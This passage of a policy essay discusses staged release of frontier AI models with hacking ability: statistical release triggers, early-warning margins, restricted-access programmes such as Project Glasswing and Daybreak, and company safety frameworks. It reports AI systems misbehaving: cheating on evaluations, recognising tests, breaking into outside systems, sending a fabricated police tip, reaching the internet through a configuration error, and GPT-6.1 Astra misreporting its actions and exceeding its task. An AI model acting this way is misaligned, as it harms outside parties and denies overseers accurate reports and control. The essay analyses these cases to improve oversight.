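More runs do not correct faults in the test itself. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off security alerts, so the network was an easier target than a well-defended company. AISI also expected better results with more computing power. The weak defences make the estimate too high and the limited computing power makes it too low, and a narrow interval would not reveal either error.

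### Looking at the data more than once

The more often a company checks its data, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. If misuse hasn't changed and the company tests for a rise at the usual 5% level, one check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Five checks of accumulating data, each at the 5% level, have about a 14% chance of producing at least one. With five separate samples the chance would be 23%. It is lower for accumulating data because each check includes the data from earlier ones.

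The weekly trigger in the table uses separate samples, and its threshold is poor. Suppose a good filter lets through 1% of attacks. It will let through more than 2 of 100 in about 8% of weeks, so the chance of at least one needless rollback over eight weeks is about 48%. A poor filter that lets through 5% of attacks has a 12% chance of passing in any single week.

A company can also advance a release too early by checking the readings repeatedly. If it checks every day and opens the next stage on the first day the readings look good, it will sooner or later get good readings by chance.

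The remedy is *sequential testing*, which sets the standard for each look so that the overall chance of error stays at a chosen level. With five planned looks, testing at about 1.6% each time keeps the total false-alarm rate at 5%. A more flexible method keeps a running score, which for the filter starts at 1. Each attack that gets through multiplies the score by 5, because the poor filter is five times as likely as the good one to let an attack through. Each blocked attack multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The company rolls back if the score reaches 20, may advance if it falls to 1/20, and otherwise keeps testing at the present stage.

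Under this rule, a good filter has at most a 5% chance of ever causing a rollback, and a poor one has at most a 5% chance of ever allowing an advance, however often the company checks the results. If the filter blocks 73 attacks in a row, the model may advance. Each attack that gets through raises the number of blocked attacks needed to advance by about 39, and if three of the first 47 attacks get through, the model is rolled back. The guarantee assumes that the attacks are independent and the filter does not change, so 73 attempts at the same trick would be weak evidence, and the score has to restart whenever the filter is changed.

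AISI has released optstop, a tool that uses a related idea to save computing power. It keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it once the estimates are precise or stable enough. Stopping based on precision also gives a developer less scope to end an evaluation when the results happen to be favorable.

### Early-warning thresholds and safety margins

If stronger safeguards take months to build, a trigger set at the dangerous level fires too late. Several safety frameworks therefore set *early-warning thresholds* below the level that would require the safeguards. The gap between the two is the *safety margin*. It has to cover any growth in capability before the next test and while the safeguards are being built, as well as whatever the test fails to measure.

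A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a stated success rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks at 80% success was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months.

Suppose a company wants stronger safeguards in place before its models can do eight-hour tasks. It tests every two months and needs four months to prepare, so if a model scores just below the warning level, capability can grow for six months before the safeguards are ready. The warning level should therefore be 4.8 hours if capability doubles every 8 months, or 3.3 hours if it doubles every 4.7 months. A company that fixed its margin in November would have had to lower the warning level three months later. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

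AISI limited each of these tests to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This makes results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. The tests were also becoming too easy. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. When a model solves every task, the test can't show whether it is slightly or far above the threshold.

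A harder replacement test stays useful for less time than people expect. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger defences and no planted route for an attack. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

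These results should be discounted somewhat, because a set-up error gave the models more network access than AISI intended, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching. Even so, a trigger based only on solving Zero Energy would have given no warning, because the success rate went from 0% to 100% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

Measures of partial progress are better for early warning. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. Mythos Preview later averaged 22 and finished some runs. Tests with several levels of difficulty can also give early warning. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any at the top level, so that level could still show progress by a later model.

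### When the readings are wrong or late

The scoring rule affected GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon on software tasks more than the number of runs did. METR, a research non-profit that measures these time horizons, published three estimates for the model: about 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimate depends on how METR scores runs in which the model cheated, and is lower if those runs count as failures than if they count as successes. If a company had set a trigger at 24 hours, whether the release stopped would have depended on how it scored those runs.

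A trigger therefore has to include the scoring rule. When deciding whether to stop a release, it seems sensible to use the highest estimate the evidence reasonably supports, because a model that cheats on a task may also be able to do it honestly. The company should also count the cheating separately, because it is evidence of how the model behaves when it cannot easily reach its goal.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. When tested, a model that can tell the difference could behave better than it does with customers or perform below its real ability. Logs from a restricted stage can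 help check for this because they record real work.

A model can also do harm if it mistakes real systems for a simulation. Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions on real systems after being told that they were in an offline simulation. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the machines connected to the internet. This account comes from *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive at a security company.

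AI developers took months to detect, report or confirm several incidents in 2026. In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI learned of this in August and notified Australia 84 days after the incident, according to TechRadar. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to police in Philadelphia on 18 July, and nobody detected it for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

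These delays arose in training and testing, where developers control the environment and keep the logs, so detecting misuse by customers may well be harder. Closer supervision can shorten the delays. For example, AISI told OpenAI on 3 August about out-of-scope actions in a test that had begun on 25 July. But both a 30-day and a 60-day stage would have ended before anyone detected the Philadelphia tip.

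The vetted stage in the invented policy stops after "one confirmed attack on an outsider". With delays like these, that trigger could easily fire only after the model has reached the public. The company should require staff to finish reviewing the logs before the release advances, and the trigger should still apply when an old incident comes to light. The company should also keep the logs long enough to investigate such incidents. TechRadar notes that organisations typically keep theirs for 90 days, so the evidence may be gone before a victim hears of the incident.

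### Conditions for restarting

Once a trigger has stopped a release, the company needs a rule for restarting it. The most detailed official guidance so far covers incidents in training and testing. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for "super intelligence", which ExecutiveGov explains is the term US agencies now use for AI. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy such systems.

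The seventh practice covers recovery. According to the National Law Review, before restarting an AI agent an organisation should:

- rebuild the system from verified copies of the model weights, software and tool settings;
- patch or report any vulnerability that the agent exploited;
- check that monitors, logs, network restrictions, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits all work;
- verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it;
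- document the decision to restart and the remaining risk, and prepare a report on the incident.

If the incident happened in training, recovery should not reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident or make similar behaviour harder to detect. Senior leaders should also be satisfied with the level of risk before work resumes, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

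Replaying the incident is a good test because it links the restart to the fault that caused the stop. But AI systems can act differently under similar conditions, so one successful replay proves little. Even if the new controls catch the agent in all 30 of 30 replays, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate is about 10%, by the rule of three. A company adopting this practice should therefore set the number of replays in advance.

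A company using the practices for a public release would also need a broader definition of an incident. The existing definition covers "uninstructed" actions and treats anything an attacker induces the agent to do as instructed. It would therefore exclude a customer's use of a model to break into a hospital, the kind of misuse that a staged release of hacking capabilities is meant to limit. The guidance does define a near-miss as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one. Near-misses should be more common than incidents, so a release rule that counts them would have more data in a small stage.

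## Does restricted early access give defenders useful time?

So far, the benefit of a first stage has been what the developer learns from it. When the model is good at hacking, security teams with early access can also find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers have an equally good model.

When the model suggests a possible flaw, someone has to check that it is real and report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers then publish a fix, called a patch, which users have to install. Users remain exposed until they install it, and their risk may even rise for a while after the patch is published, because attackers can study it to find out what it repairs. The useful time is the length of the restricted stage minus the time needed to find the flaw, fix it and install the patch.

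Any head start that restricted access gives defenders ends when attackers get an equally capable tool, and the developer does not fully control when that happens. A rival may release one, an outsider may gain access to the restricted model, or a comparable open-weight model may appear.

### An example in days

Suppose the restricted stage lasts 90 days. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that serious flaws found by its Claude Mythos Preview model take two weeks to patch on average. It also describes the industry practice of waiting about 45 days after a patch before publishing details, so that users can update. Assuming checking and reporting take another 7 days, the whole process takes 66 of the 90 days.

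| Model finds the flaw | Maintainers publish the patch | Users have installed it | Margin before day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Day 22 | Day 67 | 23 days |
| Day 10 | Day 31 | Day 76 | 14 days |
| Day 24 | Day 45 | Day 90 | None |
| Day 60 | Day 81 | Day 126 | 36 days late |

Defenders therefore benefit fully only from flaws found in the first 24 days. If the software updates itself within a week, the process takes 28 days, and flaws found by day 62 are closed in time. Faster installation helps as much as a longer stage, without making other users wait for the model.

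In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. She expects dangerous capabilities to spread eventually and wants society to use the buffer to prepare. A restricted stage gives some defenders the actual tool during the buffer, but it does not lengthen the buffer if other developers carry on as before.

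Patching is only one way to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) distinguishes measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. For hacking, these could be prosecuting attackers, patching software and keeping backups. Defenders who cannot patch in time can still require a second proof of identity at login or separate their most important systems from the rest of the network. Such measures also work against undiscovered flaws.

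### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners that would get access instead: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model to scan their own code and open-source code, and to test their own systems by attacking them.

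Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

By then the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers had already patched both.

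By 22 May, the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

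Anthropic made general release conditional on better safeguards but did not specify how it would measure them. In April, it said it needed safeguards that detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs and that it would try them first on a less risky model. On 2 June, it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards that were robust enough and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later, it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class.

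Fable 5's filters blocked some high-risk requests about hacking and biology and passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Anthropic deliberately made the filters conservative and accepted that they would also divert some legitimate security work. These safeguards may well have been enough to meet the condition, but, as with GPT-2, outsiders had no published threshold to check them against.

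### How long did the head start last?

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a group of outsiders reached the model on launch day by guessing its web address. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also used information from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training company, according to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign of an effect on its core systems.

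This was less serious than a theft of the weights, because Anthropic could still revoke the group's access. But it shows that a restricted stage is only as secure as the contractors who can reach the model.

Estimates of Anthropic's lead over other developers differ widely. In June, the company expected many others to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, which would put the earliest about 240 days after Glasswing's launch. Users could install many patches in that time. But the sceptics Epoch AI cited pointed to GPT-5.5 as a match, and OpenAI released it only about two weeks after Glasswing began.

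If the sceptics are right, the useful time depended mostly on GPT-5.5's safeguards. As long as the safeguards held, attackers had no equal tool and defenders kept their head start. If attackers could get round them, defenders had only two weeks, too short for almost any flaw to go through all the steps in the example. AISI's testers had found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested, though some took hours of expert work, so the useful time was probably somewhere between these two cases.

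### Fixing is much slower than finding

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) posted the May figures to a security mailing list under the title *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so they can be compared with the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
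| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these 164 days, maintainers patched about three flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21. At that patching rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog alone. Anthropic also had thousands of confirmed flaws it had not yet reported, because people have to check each one and write the report.

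The two-week average may understate how long patches take, because it presumably covers only flaws that maintainers have already patched and so leaves out the slow ones. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Some of those reports were recent, but Anthropic acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to report more slowly. If a typical flaw takes 60 days to patch instead of 14, the process in the example takes 112 days, which leaves no useful time in a 90-day stage.

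The backlog probably looks worse than it is. Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers publish without announcing them. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers, and some of these may be false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the number of reports fell between October and November because many duplicated the company's other findings.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, checked Anthropic's records after nearly five months. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched, but the detailed ledger listed only 202. Of the flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Many unpatched flaws may therefore be less urgent than Anthropic's early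 figures suggested. Even by the dashboard's higher count, patching did not speed up after Garrity's check, staying at about three flaws a day.

Garrity also found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. In an earlier look at the ledger, VulnCheck noted that another company, AISLE, had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic's report. This weakens the idea that only holders of the restricted model are finding these flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details.

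Companies that repair their own code seem to be much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, but the customers also didn't have to persuade a volunteer to read a report. Early access probably helps most where one organisation finds the flaw, writes the patch and sends it to users automatically, as Mozilla does with Firefox. It helps least where hundreds of manufacturers have copied a volunteer's library into their own products.

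Defenders want the time to prevent attacks, but none of these figures measures how many were prevented. CyberScoop reports that the Cloud Security Alliance and two other security organisations said defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, as attackers use AI to exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them.

### OpenAI's trusted access and Daybreak

OpenAI released its general models to the public and reserved looser safeguards for vetted users. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) announced a limited preview of a model for security work. In August, the company divided Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models with fewer requests blocked, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for tasks such as writing working attacks.

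OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models complied with requests for advanced hacking work under different access tiers. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of requests under its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0% with Red access. Most defenders do not need to write attacks, but some need to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates at several companies.

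OpenAI planned a sharper split in access for GPT-6 Astra. It had concluded that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI would release a version to the public but limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level* adds that access would then expand through Daybreak Blue.

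By late November, that expansion was only partial. OpenAI gave Blue users looser safeguards on Astra only if their organisation also had Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red access itself, and GPT-6 Cyber required Red access and a further approval.

Anthropic moved towards a similar system in October, when it opened three tiers and transferred the Glasswing members to the highest one. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's Daybreak rules.

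| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tier open to individuals | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| Tier for professional attackers | Red Team Access, up to 75 users per organisation | Daybreak Red, organisations only |
| Narrowest access | Specialized Access, up to 25 users, for testing systems such as power grids | GPT-6 Cyber, by separate approval |
| Vetting | Identity or business checks; proof of past testing work for the upper tiers | Identity, intended use and security capabilities |
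| Account security | Short-lived keys; background checks for the upper tiers | Hardware security keys for individuals |
| Work for outside customers | Separate approval | Separate partner programme |

Both companies monitor use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, data from Mythos models is kept for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, with exemptions for some customers. The fabricated police tip went undetected for more than twice that long.

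Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI can close an account just as quickly. These powers allow a fast response to unforeseen kinds of misuse, but they are not triggers, because users cannot tell in advance what would make them lose access. Under Anthropic's one automatic rule, an upper-tier organisation that exceeds its user limit on the developer console loses the looser safeguards in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

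Companies can also share the benefits of a model without letting people prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products in which Mythos 5 works in the background and the customer receives only a patch or an alert. This is probably the best way to widen defensive use quickly, because customers cannot ask the model for an attack. Some risk remains, because an attacker can copy open-source code, scan it as their own, and learn its flaws.

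### Who is left out, and who profits

Axios described Anthropic and OpenAI as kingmakers in June, after organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security vendor with the model can offer customers something that rivals without access can't. OpenAI began letting selected vendors build its restricted models into their products that same month, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Small firms left out of the first stage may end up buying protection from vendors that were included.

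Starting with large companies makes sense because one patch to a common operating system protects everyone who installs it. The number of people who depend on an organisation's software is therefore a sensible criterion for early access. It justifies giving Microsoft the model before a local software firm, but it is a less convincing reason to prefer one security vendor over its competitor.

Vetting is also harder for small firms. A small testing company without a recognised accreditation must show Anthropic a year of registration, two certified testers and recent work for a client, as well as background checks and controlled devices. These requirements are reasonable, because an attacker can easily set up a company, but a large bank already has most of the paperwork. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications in two weeks and says reviews are taking longer. In the 90-day example,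 a two-week wait would take more than half of the 24 days in which a discovery is fully useful.

Maintainers of free software can now apply to Anthropic and OpenAI for access as individuals, and Anthropic aims to answer applications for its lowest tier within two days. Anthropic has also added a fund of $35 million in credits for securing open-source projects. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for maintainers, local governments, community banks and others.

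These sums are large, but they mostly pay for use of the companies' own models. Of the $104 million Anthropic committed at the launch of Glasswing, only $4 million was cash for open-source organisations. Maintainers who ask for fewer reports are short of time, so paying people to write and review patches would probably help them more than additional credits would. Credits can help if the model writes patches that maintainers can trust, which is one of the uses Anthropic's fund is meant to support.

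Some foreign defenders received access, but their access is less assured than that of US organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were given access. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5, the company first restored it to a set of US organisations. Anthropic also reviews every application for its highest tier with the US government. A European grid operator that relies on the model could lose it through a decision its own government has no say in.

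Someone has to choose who gets the model first, because giving it to everyone at once would end the restricted stage. That does not have to be the company selling the model. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might be best placed to do this work in the medium term, an idea similar to the neutral "staged release board" proposed in 2021. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals, but it would need to decide quickly.

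### Biological misuse

The case for a head start is much weaker when the danger is a biological weapon. Maintainers can copy a software patch to a billion machines at almost no cost, but protecting people takes vaccines, drugs or equipment that must be tested, manufactured and delivered. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first Western regulator authorised a vaccine that December. Even that exceptionally fast process took far longer than a 90-day stage. Vaccinating most of the world took at least another year.

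Defenders cannot use the model to list the human body's weaknesses and fix them one by one. They would have to guess which of many possible pathogens an attacker might choose. General defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, cleaning indoor air and detecting outbreaks early, work against many pathogens. These defences take years to build, and governments can start on most of them without access to a restricted model.

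AI may speed up vaccine design, but design was already a small part of the time needed to deliver a vaccine. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the viral genome's publication, and trials and manufacturing took up most of the rest of the year. Anthropic now gives vetted life scientists access to Mythos 5.2, while its public Fable models block or limit risky biology requests. This arrangement can support useful research and keep the capability away from some attackers. It would have to last for years to give society time to build its defences, and other developers would have to restrict access too.

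## Do developers keep the release rules they write in advance?

Developers have repeatedly stopped or delayed models when they saw danger, but rarely by following a precise written rule. In 2026, OpenAI kept working on one model even though a rule seemed to require a halt, and it shelved another that had not triggered any published threshold. Anthropic never had to pause development before it dropped its promise to do so.

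Most of these promises are *if-then commitments*. In a 2024 primer, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that these commitments require certain safeguards if a model has a certain capability, and that the developer will delay deployment or development until those safeguards are in place.

The primer's example is a model that could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could deploy such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and would have to store the weights where terrorists were highly unlikely to obtain them. If it could not do both, it should not deploy the model or even keep it. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on this commitment, because a developer whose models never reach the threshold has to do little more than test them.

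Nobody can test this threshold directly, since that would mean having volunteers build the weapon. Developers use easier tests instead, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A poor score suggests that the model is not dangerous, but a good score proves little, so the developer has to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold. This leaves the developer a lot of discretion, even when the threshold looks firm.

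### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, *High* and *Critical*, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model with *High* capability significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended networks. OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with *Critical* capability creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

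OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. The group has no veto and may not "filibuster", so leadership can decide without it. Any employee can report a suspected breach.

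When test results are unclear, the advisory group can ask for deeper tests. The framework has no deadline for these tests and no stated default if they are unfinished on the planned launch day. Since a High model must have sufficient safeguards before release, the natural reading is that the release waits by default. But the chief executive can act without the advisory group, so a missing recommendation would not necessarily stop a release.

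OpenAI mentions staged release in this framework only as an example of a possible safeguard. It lists "iterated deployment to wider user groups" with monitoring for abuse, but sets no conditions for moving from one group to the next.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One threshold is a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic plans to keep its filters, access controls and outside testing for such models at least as strong as they already are. Another threshold is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The industry-wide recommendation for this threshold includes security against theft of the weights by well-resourced attackers, while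 Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects.

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it explains whether it believes a model's benefits justify its risks. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an outside review of these reports and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's history of the policy. These powers could help the Trust expose a poor decision, but they do not let it veto a release. Anthropic also acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, so outsiders cannot tell in advance which test results would stop a release.

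Google DeepMind's 2024 framework defined dangerous capability levels and a range of safeguards, but left matching safeguards to levels for a later version. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, Google would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". Those protocols could be as mild as a more precise warning test, so the clause did not guarantee a hold.

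### How the frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, the supporting quotation and their reasoning. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

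The table also shows the score a company would get if it adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other treatment of risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

The gap is largest in governance, where companies could most easily copy practices from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most companies also used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say.

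These grades depend on judgement, and low scores partly reflect how new the field is. Stelling and colleagues also graded commitments more on whether they were present than on how good they were, and did not check whether companies kept them. METR, the UK's AISI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have compared the frameworks' common elements without scoring them. These usually include thresholds, safeguards, conditions for pausing and some account of who is responsible. The scored assessment is more informative here because a company can have all of these elements and still leave every release decision to its own discretion.

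Kembery and Reed found in 2024 that frameworks lacked a procedure for deciding who should get which kind of access. OpenAI's 2025 framework only partly fills this gap. The company can vary access between users, but it does not say what evidence would justify giving the next group access to a model.

### GPT-6 Astra and the rule for Critical models

OpenAI's rule for Critical cyber capability requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to test this rule.

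The table draws on three OpenAI posts: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the later *Path to Astra*. The last date comes from AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls |
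| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training; kept its largest planned training run on hold but continued smaller ones |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Named Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Began the rollout, with the advanced hacking functions reserved for a small group |

On a strict reading of its framework, OpenAI should have halted all development of Astra on 7 August. It had reason to think the model was Critical, and the framework gave examples of adequate safeguards only for the High level. OpenAI instead paused part of the work and continued the rest under tighter controls. The most visible pause, a two-week halt in training, followed the Hugging Face incident, according to OpenAI. In that incident, its agents broke into another company's systems during a hacking test. Astra was not involved, so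 the training pause was not simply a response to the Critical threshold.

A more lenient reading is also defensible. The halt applies to a model that has reached the Critical threshold, and OpenAI did not conclude until 1 September that Astra had reached it. The framework requires additional safeguards during development for a model that may be approaching the threshold, and OpenAI introduced them. The rule also requires OpenAI to have "specified" a Critical standard, but not to have published it.

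This dispute is hard to settle because OpenAI never set out a Critical standard that outsiders could test. It came closest on 1 September, when it wrote that safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from carrying out certain attacks and must quickly contain unauthorised actions by the model. But it did not specify how robust the safeguards had to be, and it had already restarted the large training run by then.

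OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August it was still rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later it classified Astra as Critical under the existing thresholds and announced no new version. OpenAI appears not to have met its expectation, though this was not a firm promise.

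The decision to release Astra is easier to reconcile with the text, mainly because OpenAI had made it more permissive. Under the earlier version described by the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or lower once their safeguards were in place. The 2025 version replaced that limit with a judgment about whether safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that it was very unclear what level of assurance would be enough even for High models.

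OpenAI had evidence of improvement. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time with its production safeguards off, while Astra never tried. But OpenAI said it would publish the fuller results only on launch day. Axios reported on 1 September that the company would not give a release date, and the rollout began two days later. Outsiders therefore had little time to challenge OpenAI's judgement before it took effect.

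That August, OpenAI wrote a much more precise rule for its own training runs. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's framework has no comparable rule for public releases, with a trigger, a deadline and a default pause, although release decisions usually allow far more than 30 minutes.

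OpenAI has since stopped work on a larger scale. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI also built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and an unpublished bar

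OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user.

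This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a valuable release. OpenAI had planned to build the model into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, and the announcement came shortly before its developer conference. A company that cared only about sales would probably have released the model with a warning.

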